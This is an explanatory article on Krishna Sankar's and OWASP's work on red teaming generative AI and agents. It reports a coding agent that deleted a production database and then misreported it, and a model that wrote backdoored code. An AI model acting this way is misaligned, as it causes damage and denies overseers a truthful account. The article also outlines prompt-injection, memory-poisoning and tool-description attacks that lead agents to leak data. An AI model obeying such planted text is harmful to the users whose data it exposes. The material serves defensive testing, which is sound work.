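# Krishna Sankar on red teaming and securing generative AI

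## Who Krishna Sankar is and where his views are recorded

Krishna Sankar is an engineer and data scientist who works on the security of generative AI, systems that produce new text, images or other content. His public work on the subject is about red teaming, which means testing a system or organization by acting as an adversary with a set objective would. In June 2024 he and Sandy Dunn wrote a proposal, *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation Guidelines Initiative*, for the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes free security guidance. OWASP took up the idea and published the *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* in January 2025, with 27 contributors, Sankar first among them. These two documents contain most of the public evidence of his views, but he wrote both with others, so anyone reporting his views has to keep track of who wrote what.

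### Red teaming, penetration testing and the terms for AI

Red teaming is older than generative AI. In cybersecurity, the exercise follows the course of a real intrusion. According to OWASP's guide, the team usually studies its target, gains a foothold, raises its access rights, moves from one machine to the next and extracts data, then cleans up and reports.

People often confuse red teaming with penetration testing. In the meeting slides of OWASP's *AI Red Teaming Initiative* (2024), a participant in the group that drafted the guide remarked that many executives do not know the difference. Sankar and Dunn had added an appendix on it to their proposal, with links to three security and consulting firms, so the distinction comes from the industry. A penetration tester looks for as many weaknesses as possible within an agreed scope, usually technical infrastructure, and often with the client's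 IT staff's knowledge and help. A red team has a goal and tries to reach it unnoticed, by any route a real attacker might take, including deceiving employees or walking into the building. For example, a penetration tester would report every flaw they found in a bank's payment website, while a red team told to obtain the customer database might ignore the website and telephone the help desk. The red team's report would also cover whether anyone at the bank noticed. For that reason, the appendix recommends red teaming to organizations that have already dealt with their basic weaknesses, and penetration testing to organizations at any stage.

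Most of the systems that concern Sankar are built around a large language model (LLM), which takes in text and generates text in reply. The guide's contributors use "LLM" more broadly, for any model that generates new content, including images and plans of action, because for a red team the similarities between these models matter more than their differences.

Companies usually surround the model with guardrails, which are filters or rules that block or change unwanted inputs and outputs. For example, guardrails make a chatbot refuse to explain how to make an illegal drug. A visitor to the 2023 DEF CON hacking convention called these guardrails brittle in *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should prevent.

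Prompt injection is a different kind of attack, in which an attacker's text makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of its operator or user. For example, if an assistant summarizes a customer's incoming e-mail, an outsider could send a message containing an instruction to forward the customer's account details. If the assistant obeys, the customer has done nothing wrong and may never see the instruction.

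An evaluation is a test that scores a model or application on a set of cases, such as several hundred questions with known answers. Developers can rerun it after every change and compare the scores, which they cannot easily do with a human attacker's improvised attempts.

### Sankar's career

In February 2025, the program of DeveloperWeek (2025), a conference for software developers, listed Sankar as senior vice president and Distinguished Engineer at U.S. Bank. It described his field as generative AI red teaming, guardrails and explainability (explaining why a model gave a particular output).

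Sankar had experience in both security and data science before language models became a security problem. The two fields have tended to test software in quite different ways. A biography on O'Reilly's *Krishna Sankar* page, which accompanies a 2010 video course, credits him with books on the security of Cisco's wireless networks and on business uses of the web, and with co-chairing an industry group on cloud computing. A later biography, PyData's *Krishna Sankar*, is mostly about data science. By then he was working on autonomous vehicles at Volvo Cars, having been a Distinguished Engineer at Cisco and then chief data scientist at blackarrow.tv. He had also given conference tutorials on machine learning and talks on predicting American football results.

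Other people share his name, but these biographies are linked by a shared detail, since both describe a man who judges at Lego robotics competitions. In OWASP's podcast episode *Effective AI Red Teaming Best Practices With Krishna Sankar* (2024), the hosts introduced him through his background in autonomous systems, his work on AI in financial services and his passion for Lego. Those details fit Volvo, U.S. Bank and the competitions, respectively.

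In the 2024 proposal, Sankar pointed readers to a public collection of papers, metrics and benchmarks on AI red teaming that he keeps on the code-sharing site GitHub, and described it as being in its "very initial stages". The proposal's references include a second collection under the same account, on evaluating language models. The 2025 guide lists both collections in its references.

### From the proposal to the guide

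OWASP already had a well-known document on the subject, its Top 10 for LLM applications, which OWASP (2024) describes as helping developers and security staff decide which risks to deal with first. The 2025 edition broadened an entry on overloading a system to include runaway costs. It also added an entry on the databases behind retrieval-augmented generation, which gives a model documents fetched for the question to base its answer on. For Sankar and Dunn, such a list answered the "what" question of which risks should worry a company that deploys an application containing a language model, and they wanted to answer the "how".

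They opened by complaining that generative AI red teaming was, as of 7 June 2024, "still a black art". They meant that nobody had properly defined or standardized the methods, the tests, the interpretation of results or the fixes that should follow. The first version has the same date. A second, on 10 June, was more focused after comments from "Steve, Jason & Scott", and a third, on 14 June, added details from John Sotiropoulos, who handled the project's alignment with outside standards. A fourth version later replaced the third.

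"Black art" was strong language, but the complaint behind it was common in the field. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues wrote in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that significant questions remained about what AI red teaming means and how it relates to the conventional practice. NVIDIA describes a rough division in industry between red teaming for cybersecurity and red teaming for content. OWASP has drawn the boundary in more than one place, and OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* concentrates on AI-specific security tests and leaves conventional penetration testing to other resources. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) drew on Microsoft's experience with more than a hundred products and still reported many open questions about how to conduct red teaming operations.

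OWASP's *Red Teaming* (2024), an appeal for volunteers dated 12 September, named Sankar and Dunn as team leads and announced calls every two weeks from 18 September. It also cited legal demands for adversarial testing of certain models in President Biden's executive order of October 2023 (since revoked) and the European Union's AI Act. Much of the appeal, including its goals and expected outcomes, repeats the June proposal almost word for word.

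The slides of the working meetings show that the group was in some hurry. One adviser, signing as Steve, urged it to keep the first version tight, because many others were working on the same subject and such projects easily run late. An early schedule put publication on 19 February 2025, and by mid-November the group had moved the date to 12 March. The guide came out well before both dates. OWASP (2025) announced it on 22 January, and version 1.0 is dated the following day. In early November the group was also discussing a separate testing guide for the Top 10 with people from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and the security-testing company Synack.

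Sankar made two solo appearances around that time. On 12 December 2024 he was the guest on the 35-minute second episode of OWASP's *The GenAI Security Podcast*. The podcast had seven episodes by April 2025, including one that month on continuous red teaming, but only the second has his name in its title. On 20 February 2025 he had a 25-minute online slot in the security part of DeveloperWeek.

The initiative's leads have since changed. OWASP's *Red Teaming* page now lists Sonu Kumar, one of the guide's four reviewers, and Jason Ross, its second-listed contributor. CyberRisk Alliance's *Jason Ross* page also lists Ross as co-lead and as working in product security at Salesforce. The Top 10 has a 2026 edition, and the wider project has more than 30,000 members, according to OWASP (2026). OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* page lists newer documents alongside the guide, including a red-teaming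 manual. Sankar's own dated statements fall between June 2024 and February 2025, and the newer documents are evidence of the project's later direction, which may or may not be the one he would have chosen.

### Attributing views to Sankar

Very little of this material is Sankar's alone. The GitHub collections are, but they consist of other people's papers, so they show what he thinks is worth reading, not necessarily what he agrees with. The podcast's hosts wrote its description, which mentions best practices, a mature red-teaming strategy and the "somewhat daunting" idea of artificial general intelligence (AI that would match people across most kinds of mental work). The description is good evidence that he discussed these subjects, but it doesn't quote him or give any evidence of his position on them. The DeveloperWeek program lists a name, a time slot and a short biography, but no summary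 of the talk.

Several notes in the meeting slides use the first person, but Sankar's role as team leader isn't enough to attribute them to him. One unsigned note mentions a proposal for a two-hour laboratory session in which participants would compete to attack an AI system. Another slide puts the name "ads" beside the same kind of contest, so someone else may well have written the note.

The proposal is by Sankar and Dunn, whose names appear at the foot of every page. The "I" who owns the GitHub collection is Sankar, while Dunn appears in the third person as the colleague who helped raise the "what" question and wrote the closing invitation to volunteers. Sankar probably drafted most of the rest, but because Dunn also put her name to it, it is safest to credit its arguments to both of them.

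Some passages in the proposal come from neither Sankar nor Dunn. They credit Sotiropoulos with the distinction between scanning for vulnerabilities and running evaluations, and with the phrase "Standardised Evaluations to boost trust", which they used as the name of a goal. They also kept a note in which he disagrees with their plan for a later project mapping the Top 10 onto other standards. He wrote that few people use such mappings except those who compile compliance documents or vendor reports, and that what was missing was a guide to how the standards fit together.

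Attributing views to Sankar is harder with the guide, because 27 people contributed and OWASP does not say who wrote each section. The list of contributors is not alphabetical. Sankar is listed first and was a team lead, which suggests he did a large part of the work, but position is weak evidence because Dunn, the other lead, is listed fifteenth. Sotiropoulos is not listed.

According to the slides, the group's volunteers could write their material in separate documents for a coordinator to merge, and were not to worry about wording, overlap or even relevance. The guide still shows signs of this process. Its best practices include two neighbouring entries on realistic test environments that make nearly the same point, and an entry on continuous monitoring refers the reader to the wrong appendix. A coordinator who merges text in this way accepts it for publication, but he doesn't necessarily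 believe every sentence and may have been overruled on some points.

The guide nevertheless clearly builds on the proposal. The first seven entries in its reference list are the proposal's seven references, in the same order, and the three aims of security, safety and trust appear in both. There is a fairly good case for attributing an idea to Sankar if it appears in both documents, but if it appears only in the guide, the evidence shows at most that he helped produce a document containing it.

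In June 2024 Sankar and Dunn described red teaming as an approach "employed by human testers". By January 2025 the guide described it as a combination of human expertise with automation and AI tools, and had added gaps in performance to what a red team should look for. Sankar may have changed his mind, written the new wording himself, or accepted another contributor's.

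## Why he says red teaming is more than finding jailbreaks

A jailbreak shows that a determined user can get past a model's safeguards. In their 2024 proposal, Sankar and Dunn wanted red teams to look more broadly for unsafe material, inaccuracies, answers outside the system's purpose, and risks that appear only once people are using the system. Including inaccuracies takes the definition well beyond jailbreaks, because a customer can ask a polite question and get a false answer without bypassing any safeguards, which may have worked as intended.

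Sankar and Dunn called red teaming generative AI "slightly different" from traditional red teaming and listed four differences. A language model accepts a practically unlimited range of inputs, so it can fail without a break-in, and a red team needs other aims besides security. Some failures lie in the model or in the documents it uses, so the remedies include retraining and better retrieval as well as stronger defences. Whether an output counts as a failure also depends on what the application is for.

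*How (not) to hack AI?*, an abstract for a 2025 machine-learning workshop, makes the related complaint that work on advanced jailbreaking methods has taken up a disproportionate share of the research literature, with too little thought about whether the jailbreaks matter for safety in practice.

### The range of possible inputs

A bank's transfer form takes an amount and an account number, so a tester can list the kinds of entry it should reject, but a chatbot accepts any sentence. Sankar and Dunn wrote that the "aperture" of what is possible for a language model is "infinitely wide", so testers have to infer what knowledge the model contains from a sample of its answers. They would ask questions with known answers and compare the replies with a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between things, such as a type of account and its monthly fee.

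Testers would also check implicatures, the things a sentence suggests without stating. If an assistant tells a customer that the first transfer each month is free, the customer will reasonably conclude that the second one costs money. If all transfers are free, the reply is literally true but misleading.

The comparison with traditional red teaming is weaker. Sankar and Dunn wrote that traditional red teams test systems with random inputs, but that describes fuzzing, in which a program feeds random or malformed data to software until something breaks. The appendix to their own proposal describes red teaming as "targeted and objective-oriented". Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the practice to Prussian war games and to Cold War simulations in which the red team stood for the Soviet Union. That history also counts against Sankar and Dunn's description,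 because a team that imitates a particular enemy doesn't choose its moves at random.

The premise holds without the comparison, because testers of generative AI do have more trouble telling whether an attack succeeded. A traditional red team sent to get the customer database either gets it or doesn't. OWASP's guide leaves random inputs out of its list of differences and makes this point instead. Traditional teams look for well-defined compromises, such as the theft of an administrator's credentials, whereas a generative model can give different answers to the same question. If a model is right a little over nine times in ten, it will sometimes be wrong without being attacked, so a tester who sees a wrong answer has to work out whether an attack caused it.

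Sankar and Dunn also concluded under this heading that AI red teaming is mainly a way of reducing risk and is "not pen testing". A wide range of inputs doesn't establish that by itself, because a penetration tester could also try many sentences on a chatbot and report only the ones that exposed data. The conclusion depends on their second difference, the additional aims of red teaming.

### Security, safety and trust

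Sankar and Dunn defined three aims. Security means protecting the operator, the organization that runs the system, and it includes the traditional goals of keeping data confidential, preventing unauthorized changes and keeping the service available. Safety means protecting users. Trust means building users' confidence. They matched each aim to a kind of risk and a way of testing for it:

| Aim | Risk | Way of testing |
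|---|---|---|
| Security | Prompt and data risk | Adversarial attacks and scanning for vulnerabilities |
| Safety | Interaction risk: bias, toxic language, misinformation | Evaluations |
| Trust | Knowledge risk: hallucinations (false or unsupported content presented as fact), irrelevant answers | Evaluations that take in the whole application, including the documents it retrieves |

Suppose a bank puts an assistant on its website. If a stranger talks the assistant into revealing another customer's balance, security has failed, and the red team would look for this by attacking the assistant. If the assistant insults a customer who writes in broken English, safety has failed. The team would test for this by sending messages in the style of many different customers and scoring the replies. If the assistant quotes an overdraft fee of $15 when the real fee is $35, trust has failed, and the team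 would find the error by checking answers against the bank's price list.

Sotiropoulos's distinction between vulnerability scanning and evaluations explains why the first case needs to be treated differently from the other two. Vulnerabilities keep emerging no matter how much developers improve the model or its retrieval. Giving the assistant an up-to-date price list would probably correct the fee, but it wouldn't stop the stranger.

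The definitions overlap in a way the table doesn't show. The leaked balance belongs to a customer, so the failure to protect the operator has also harmed a user. "Building user confidence" makes sense as an aim only if it means justified confidence, since a fluent assistant can win confidence it doesn't deserve. The tests Sankar and Dunn proposed fit that reading because they compare answers with known facts.

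Others draw these lines differently. *Security methods, safety goals* (Leal, 2025) summarizes the view of NIST, the US standards institute: a system is safe if it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment, and secure if it keeps working under attack. By that definition, a wrong fee that costs a customer money could be a safety failure.

The guide also classifies bias differently from the proposal. The proposal puts it under safety, while the guide lists biased responses among interaction risks and also includes bias in the title of the category that covers misinformation and hallucination. Misinformation moved from interaction risk to knowledge risk. One could defend putting bias in both categories, since an assistant that is ruder to some customers mistreats them, while one that wrongly tells people from a certain district that they can't get a loan also gives them false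 information. But if an organization assigns each category to a different team, each team may assume that the other is testing for bias.

Some failures fall under all three aims. In one example from the guide, an attacker submits a product review containing a link to a fraudulent site. The model retrieves the review and includes the link in its summary, and the user clicks it.

In a less obvious version at the imaginary bank, the assistant might draw on a public help forum where someone has falsely posted that the bank no longer charges for repaying a loan early. A customer asks about the charge, the assistant repeats the post, and the customer repays the loan early and is charged. An outsider has corrupted information the operator relies on, a user has lost money, and the assistant has stated something false.

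Separate tests for each aim could easily miss this. A security test that checks whether the model obeys planted commands would find nothing, because the post contains no instruction. In an evaluation run on the bank's own documents, the model would answer correctly. The guide recommends checking whether answers are factual, relevant and grounded in the retrieved material. This answer would fail only the factual check, and only if the testers had a source other than the forum. It is therefore more useful to ask about all three aims in every incident than to sort incidents by aim.

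### The dispute over scope

Some OWASP guidance treats these problems separately. OWASP AI Exchange acknowledges that red teaming can extend beyond security, but its own testing guidance mainly covers security, and it assigns ordinary correctness to a separate activity, performance validation. Under that division, security testers would handle the wrong overdraft fee if an attacker induced it, and quality testers would handle it if the model made it up.

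The division is hard to maintain, even in the Exchange's own guidance. Under its procedure for testing prompt injection, testers judge how serious any offensive or misleading output would be in context. One of its examples is a chatbot that a user has manipulated into quoting a price that might be legally binding. Both sides therefore recognize much the same harms, but they disagree about whether the red team is responsible for harms that involve no attacker.

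The best argument for the wider scope is that organizations overlook some risks when they label the work only "security" or only "safety". Leal, who runs automated attacks on language-model assistants, reports a test of 24 models set up as company chatbots with identical guardrails. Attacks worked on every model, with success rates from low single digits to well over 60%. He argues that a company that calls such work "security" will measure breaches and neglect biased treatment and manipulation. If it calls everything "safety" and forgets the attacker, it will have impressive documents but a chatbot that a competent attacker can easily jailbreak. He recommends using security methods and judging them by how much harm they prevent. Leal's piece is opinion, and while the test results show that attackers matter, they don't show that one team should handle every kind of harm.

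A wide scope also makes claims of red teaming less informative, since a company that says it has red-teamed a product may have tested only for rude language. Feffer and colleagues asked whether red teaming is concrete enough to build regulation on or is a vague practice better suited to rallying people. As a partial answer, the guide's contributors said that everyone involved should agree on the scope and objectives of each exercise beforehand. They also pointed out that the company doesn't always get to choose the scope. Microsoft's copyright commitment to its customers, for example, requires start-ups to test for copyright problems and content abuse as well as security.

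OWASP still describes its red-teaming initiative as covering bias and user trust as well as security vulnerabilities. A newer manual covers safety and robustness alongside security. It was open for public comment in July 2026, according to NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to it.

### Evaluations as a baseline

One lesson Microsoft's red team drew from its product tests was that red teaming is not safety benchmarking. The team wanted testers to go beyond standard sets of cases and imitate real attacks. This seems to directly contradict Sankar and Dunn, who wrote that evaluations are "an integral part" of red teaming.

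In their proposal, Sankar and Dunn wanted red teams to reuse existing evaluations as a baseline assessment, such as those in Inspect, a testing framework from the British government's AI institute. The team would then look beyond the model to what they called "application semantics", meaning what the particular application is supposed to do and with what information. For example, a benchmark may show that a model is good at answering questions about finance, but not whether a bank's assistant has fetched this year's price list or last year's.

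They also wanted red teaming to contribute to evaluations in return. Once a tester finds that a planted forum post can mislead the assistant, the bank can turn the discovery into a test and run it after every update.

Both groups think a good benchmark score is not enough, so they disagree less than it first appears. They still disagree somewhat, because Sankar and Dunn assigned safety and trust to evaluations alone. A bank could follow that part of the proposal by running scored tests for insults and wrong fees, without anyone playing an attacker. Those tests would be useful quality control, but it's hard to see how they would meet Sankar and Dunn's own definition of red teaming as an "adversarial approach".

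The guide's contributors were more cautious about scores. They wrote that a model that passes most of a set of automated tests may still fail others, and that a failure may only mean the tests suit a different kind of model. Another of Microsoft's lessons is that the social harms of AI are pervasive but difficult to measure. This supports Sankar and Dunn's decision to include such harms, but weakens the case for relying on scored tests to assess them.

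### Who uses the findings

The third difference is in what the team recommends after the test. According to Sankar and Dunn, a traditional red team usually recommends stronger defences, while an AI red team also recommends better document retrieval and changes to the model, such as fine-tuning (further training on selected examples). This changes who needs the report. They named machine-learning engineers as major users of the results, along with operations staff who configure guardrails and developers who retrain models or write new rules.

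To prevent another leaked balance, the bank needs tighter control over which records the assistant can reach. Fine-tuning or a filter might deal with the insults. To correct the wrong fee, the bank probably needs a better source of prices, because a filter that blocked every mention of fees would prevent the error but also stop the assistant from answering a common question.

AI red teaming differs from traditional practice partly in degree, since a conventional red team's report can also lead engineers to rewrite software. Unlike conventional software faults, however, some AI faults come from a model's training, and there is no faulty line of code to correct. Sankar and Dunn added that an AI red team's assessment often depends on the current state of models, training methods and datasets. A report can therefore go out of date when the bank changes its model, even if the rest of the application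 is unchanged.

### Hallucination and the catch-all guardrail

The fourth difference is context, and Sankar and Dunn's main example was hallucination. They called it bad for "deterministic apps" (presumably applications that should give one correct answer) but essential for creative ones, in which they included drug discovery, protein folding, marketing and recommendation.

Well-known researchers supported the idea. The Decoder reported that Andrej Karpathy, then at OpenAI, called hallucination the great strength of language models but acknowledged that it causes problems in personal assistants. David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry, said that AI hallucinations were central to "making proteins from scratch", according to Fortune (2024). The hallucinations helped his laboratory design around 10 million proteins that do not occur in nature.

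Baker's work supports the general claim but not the example of protein folding, because designing a new protein is invention, while predicting how an existing one folds has a right answer, much like the overdraft fee question. George Makhatadze of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute found that leading structure-prediction tools routinely produce physically and chemically impossible results, and RPI (2026) presented this as a reason to keep human oversight and checks against physics. Rathkopf (2025), in *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science*, likewise treats hallucination as a threat to the reliability of science, though one that sound scientific procedures can manage.

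Invention is therefore much safer when someone checks the output before relying on it. A chemist can test a proposed molecule in the laboratory, but a bank customer will probably believe the fee they are told. So context matters even more than Sankar and Dunn suggested, because it includes what people do with the output as well as the kind of application.

Sankar and Dunn concluded from this that a catch-all guardrail for suppressing hallucination is not a valid solution. A rule that blocks every unsupported statement would stop the bank's assistant from inventing fees, but it would also stop the marketing department's writing tool from suggesting a story for an advertisement. The argument is sound, but it covers only outputs whose value depends on the use. A rule against giving account details to strangers, for example, could sensibly apply to everything the bank runs. Sankar and Dunn did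 recommend guardrails as one remedy among several.

OWASP hasn't always made the distinction. Its September 2024 appeal for volunteers listed preventing hallucinations among the things to test for. The guide returned to the proposal's view that hallucinations are harmful in some settings and useful in others. It also listed creativity, next to honesty, among the qualities that security, safety and trust are meant to serve.

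### The model as a possible adversary

The guide also says that red teams must expand the definition of an adversary to include the model and its output, and must consider the viewpoint of an affected user as well as an attacker's. This socio-technical approach examines people and their circumstances together with the technology. The proposal already aimed to protect users, but it did not call the model an adversary, so that idea is the guide contributors' and not clearly Sankar's.

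When they call the model an adversary, they don't mean that it bears ill will. In one of their examples, a developer asks for help securing an application and receives code with a hidden backdoor, which the model may have produced unintentionally. A red team that looked only for outside attackers would have no reason to examine that conversation. The word "adversary" is a stretch for a system with no objective of its own, but it adds the model's ordinary answers to the list of things to test.

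Testers who take the user's side also run different tests. Besides checking what an attacker can make the bank's assistant reveal, they might check whether a customer with limited English gets a clear and correct answer about a missed payment. Established security methods can miss such problems. The contributors noted that STRIDE, a common method for listing software threats, leaves out many social concerns, including bias.

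Majumdar and colleagues take this wider view further. They criticize current AI red teaming for concentrating on flaws in models. They want the work to begin when an organization first thinks of building a system, by asking whether AI is needed at all. At that stage, a red team at the bank might ask why the assistant should state fees when it could link to the price list. Majumdar and colleagues also want red teams to consider slower effects, such as changes in how users behave.

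They are more sceptical about how much red teaming can achieve. They think people promote it as a cure-all, when it is a small part of the tools an organization needs. Following the US cybersecurity agency CISA, they treat red teaming as a subset of testing and evaluation, whereas Sankar and Dunn treat evaluations as part of red teaming. Under Sankar and Dunn's arrangement, the bank may count on its red team to find every wrong fee. If red teaming is instead one part of evaluation, routine tests should find most of the wrong fees, and the red team can spend its time checking the assumptions behind those tests, such as the assumption that the forum posts are honest.

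Majumdar and colleagues also admit that their recommendations, which borrow heavily from cybersecurity, rely on methods developed for conventional systems that may not work on systems that behave probabilistically and depend so much on their social setting. The guide's contributors assume that such methods will work, since they kept the stages of a conventional exercise, from reconnaissance to clean-up, and added the tests for generative AI to them.

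## What changes when the system can act

The imaginary bank's assistant could do harm only through its answers. A wrong overdraft fee did no harm unless a customer believed it and acted on it. If the bank lets the same assistant issue refunds and change account details, a mistake can cost money before anyone reads the assistant's output. The assistant is then an agent, a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, which are connections to other software such as a payment service or an e-mail account.

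### What Sankar has written about agents

Sankar discussed agents in two newsletters he signed for the Top 10 project, but not in his June 2024 proposal with Dunn. In OWASP's August 2024 newsletter, he recommended a "very workable definition" of an agent: an autonomous program, built on one or more language models, that breaks a query into parts and plans a sequence of steps.

He also wrote that agents and AI red teaming were "separate and distinct for now". He added that "Red Teaming LLM Agents" was not far-fetched and might become one of the definitive use cases for agents. The phrase could mean testing agents or using them as testers. The second reading fits better, because being tested is not a use for an agent. If he meant that, he was predicting automated red teams and said little about how to test an agent.

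Most of the newsletter's discussion of agents concerns how the Top 10 should cover them. Sotiropoulos had set out three options: update the existing entries on insecure plug-ins and on excessive agency (giving a model more power to act than is safe), merge the two, or replace the plug-in entry with a new one on groups of agents. Sankar thought that people bullish on agents would choose the new entry and pragmatists the update. He gave no preference of his own but reported that Sotiropoulos leaned towards the update. Sankar thought nobody could predict how these risks would develop or how quickly, and he promised that the project would start a working group on agents whatever happened to the list.

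In OWASP's November 2024 newsletter, Sankar passed on what he called a "compelling analogy" from Steve, the red-teaming group's adviser. Steve wrote that excessive agency is like someone deciding that HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, should manage the spaceship's life support. That is a deliberate design decision, unlike a trick that gets a model to write malicious code. By Steve's argument, the bank takes on the risk when it gives the assistant power to close accounts, even if no one ever attacks it.

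He may have said more about agents on OWASP's podcast or in his February 2025 conference talk, *OWASP Top 10 Risks to LLM Applications*, on a list that includes excessive agency. The 2025 guide gives the fullest account of agents of any document with his name on it, but it states a collective position.

### From text to actions

OWASP's guide starts from a description of agents by Harrison Chase, co-founder of the agent-software company LangChain. A language model by itself only outputs text, while an agent takes a high-level task, uses the model to decide what to do, and then does it. According to the guide, agents add complexity because they chain several models together, use outside tools, draw on many sources of data and make decisions in sequence.

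A flaw can spread to each component added to the system. Suppose one model at the bank summarizes a customer's complaint about a fee, a second checks the bank's policy and a third issues the refund. If the summary gives the fee as $350 instead of $35, the third model will refund ten times the correct amount even though it is working correctly. An employee reading the same summary would probably have noticed the error. The contributors therefore want testers to check whether errors pass from one component to the next and whether the recovery mechanisms work.

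Attackers may be able to use outside data to steer the model towards particular actions, regardless of what the user wants. When the assistant could only talk, a false forum post about early repayment misled the customer. An agent that relied on the post could make the repayment itself, and the customer would find out about the charge afterwards.

An agent also acts with whatever access someone has given it, so permissions matter as much as the model. The contributors cite a set of exploits against Microsoft's Copilot assistant, presented at the Black Hat security conference in 2024. Most of these exposed sensitive data by exploiting weak search permissions in a complicated system, rather than weaknesses in the model.

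The underlying problem is older than AI. Many companies have a salary spreadsheet that far too many employees could open, and it stays private because few people know where it is. An assistant that searches everything when asked in plain language removes that accidental protection. It could find the spreadsheet even if its model resisted every jailbreak and never hallucinated.

The Copilot findings are good evidence about permissions but weaker evidence about agents, because the harm the contributors describe came from finding and displaying data, which did not depend on a long chain of decisions. The guide has no comparable real case of an error spreading from one agent to another.

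### The twelve test areas

An appendix to the guide lists twelve areas in which to test an agent. The contributors summarized them from a separate document that was still in progress. The Digital Transformation Playbook, a podcast, credits the twelve-part framework to the Cloud Security Alliance and OWASP AI Exchange. The areas are therefore further from Sankar's own thinking than most of the guide. They fall into five groups:

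| Group | Test areas | What testers check |
|---|---|---|
| Authority and goals | Authorization and control; goals and instructions | Whether the agent obeys only people entitled to command it, loses access when someone withdraws it, and keeps to its task when instructions are ambiguous |
| Memory and knowledge | Knowledge bases; memory and context; exploitation of hallucinations | Whether false information can influence decisions, whether one user's data stays out of another's session, and whether the operator can restore a clean version |
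| Links to other agents and suppliers | Communication between agents; supply chain | Whether agents trust each other too readily, and whether the operator would notice a compromised component |
| Spread of damage | Chains of impact; critical systems; exhaustion of resources | How far a failure travels, whether fail-safes contain it, and whether the service survives heavy demand |
| Oversight and traceability | Human checkers; untraceability | Whether the responsible person hears about unsafe operations, and whether records show who or what caused an action |

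Much of this is ordinary security work. Testers checked access rights and third-party software long before language models. The tests of goals and memory are newer, because an agent gets both its instructions and its facts as text and may treat one as the other.

The oversight tests cover the organization as much as the agent. The bank may require an employee to approve refunds above $1,000, but the rule doesn't work if the request goes to a mailbox nobody reads. Elsewhere in the guide, the contributors ask testers to confirm that an agent leaves decisions needing oversight to humans. They also want auditors to be able to trace each action through every intermediate step to the input that started it.

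The appendix lists what to report for each area (findings, recommendations and usually logs), but it sets no passing standard or order of priority. In the November newsletter, Sankar repeated a principle from the debate about the Top 10, that it should be "a top list, not an everything list". The appendix's twelve areas are closer to an everything list. A bank whose only agent drafts e-mails for employees to send has little reason to test communication between agents, and should probably start with what the agent can read and remember.

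### OWASP's separate list for agents

The 2025 edition of the Top 10 is closest to the merger option. It has a single entry on excessive agency, which also covers plug-ins, and no entry on groups of agents. But the project did set up a group to work on agents, the Agentic Security Initiative. OWASP's February 2025 newsletter featured the group's first guide, a reference on emerging threats and possible mitigations.

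The initiative went on to produce a Top 10 for Agentic Applications. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, presented it as one of the list's co-leads, after a public consultation that included NIST, Microsoft, Airbus and JPMorgan. The ten risks are:

- hijacking of an agent's goals
- misuse of legitimate tools
- abuse of identity and privileges
- compromised suppliers and components
- unexpected execution of code
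- poisoning of memory and context
- insecure communication between agents
- cascading failures
- exploitation of people's trust in agents
- rogue agents, which depart from their intended purpose

Six of these closely match areas in the guide's appendix: goals, privileges, suppliers, memory, communication and cascades. Resource exhaustion and untraceability have no entries of their own, although Sotiropoulos recommends detailed logging as a defence. The agreement is weak confirmation, because the people behind the two lists belonged to the same community and Sotiropoulos had led its work on agents since 2024.

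Whatever Sankar meant by "separate and distinct for now", OWASP has since made agents a larger part of its other work and no longer keeps the two subjects apart. In March 2026, OWASP (2026) added a classification of agent red teaming to its guide to security products, and in September it released an Agent Control Standard. According to the internet company Akamai, the 2026 edition of the main Top 10 also gives agents more emphasis, though prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information remain in the first two places.

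### Evidence from incidents and demonstrations

Real cases best support what the guide's contributors say about outside text and permissions. Sotiropoulos's main example is EchoLeak, an exploit in which an e-mail containing hidden instructions could make Copilot send out private data without the victim clicking on anything. Copilot used the victim's own permissions, which complicates the lesson of the Black Hat findings, where the permissions were too loose. An EchoLeak victim might have had every right to read the data, so stricter search permissions would have limited the loss without preventing it. Sotiropoulos therefore recommends content checks, monitoring and separation of duties as well as tighter access for agents.

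He describes an attack on Google's Gemini in which planted text entered the assistant's long-term memory and still influenced its answers weeks later. He adds that developers increasingly adapt agents by changing their memory instead of retraining the model. The risks of fine-tuning then arise in everyday use instead of in a controlled training process. A red team's report on an agent with memory can therefore go out of date even if nobody changes the model.

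Some failures happen without an attacker. Sotiropoulos's example of a rogue agent is the software company Replit's coding agent, which deleted a production database and then gave misleading answers instead of reporting the deletion. Steve's analogy fits this case because someone had decided to let the agent delete live data. The case also supports the guide's emphasis on traceability, since investigators could not have relied on the agent's own account.

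In February 2026, according to the consulting firm Milliman, an autonomous AI agent broke into McKinsey's internal AI platform in less than two hours and exposed 46.5 million chat messages. It got in through SQL injection, a long-known flaw that lets an outsider's input run as a database command. The incident bears out the guide contributors' warning that AI systems are built on conventional software and inherit its weaknesses. It also gives some support to Sankar's August 2024 remark, if he meant that agents would become good at finding such weaknesses.

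Milliman also reports that the security company DeepKeep red-teamed an agent built in-house, using OWASP's agent list to classify the failures. DeepKeep found ways around a guardrail.

An attack made up of permitted steps is a harder problem for testers. Yu, in *When AI Stops Answering and Starts Acting*, a talk for the USENIX Security conference, reported sessions in which every step complied with policy but the session as a whole was an attack. At the bank, an agent might be allowed to update a customer's address and to order a replacement card. Each action is routine, but together they could send a customer's card to a thief, and a red team that scored each action separately would miss the fraud. The guide's contributors had anticipated the general problem when they listed attacks that run over several steps or conversational turns.

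Yu proposes verifying every action and putting several layers of defence around the agent. Checking each action individually would not be enough, since every action in these sessions passes, so the check would also have to consider what the agent had already done. Yu's abstract gives no figures for how often such sessions occur. He also has a commercial interest in the problem, since he runs a company that sells both automated red teaming and guardrails.

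*Perfectly Compliant, Completely Compromised*, a conference session listing on Sessionize, describes a similar, smaller failure. The presenters use FinBot, a financial platform that OWASP's community made deliberately vulnerable for practice. In the demonstration, someone has secretly rewritten the descriptions of the tools an agent relies on. The agent approves a vendor, processes a payment and leaks customers' personal data in a single turn, following its instructions throughout. This shows that such an attack is possible, but not how common it is, because FinBot was built to be attacked.

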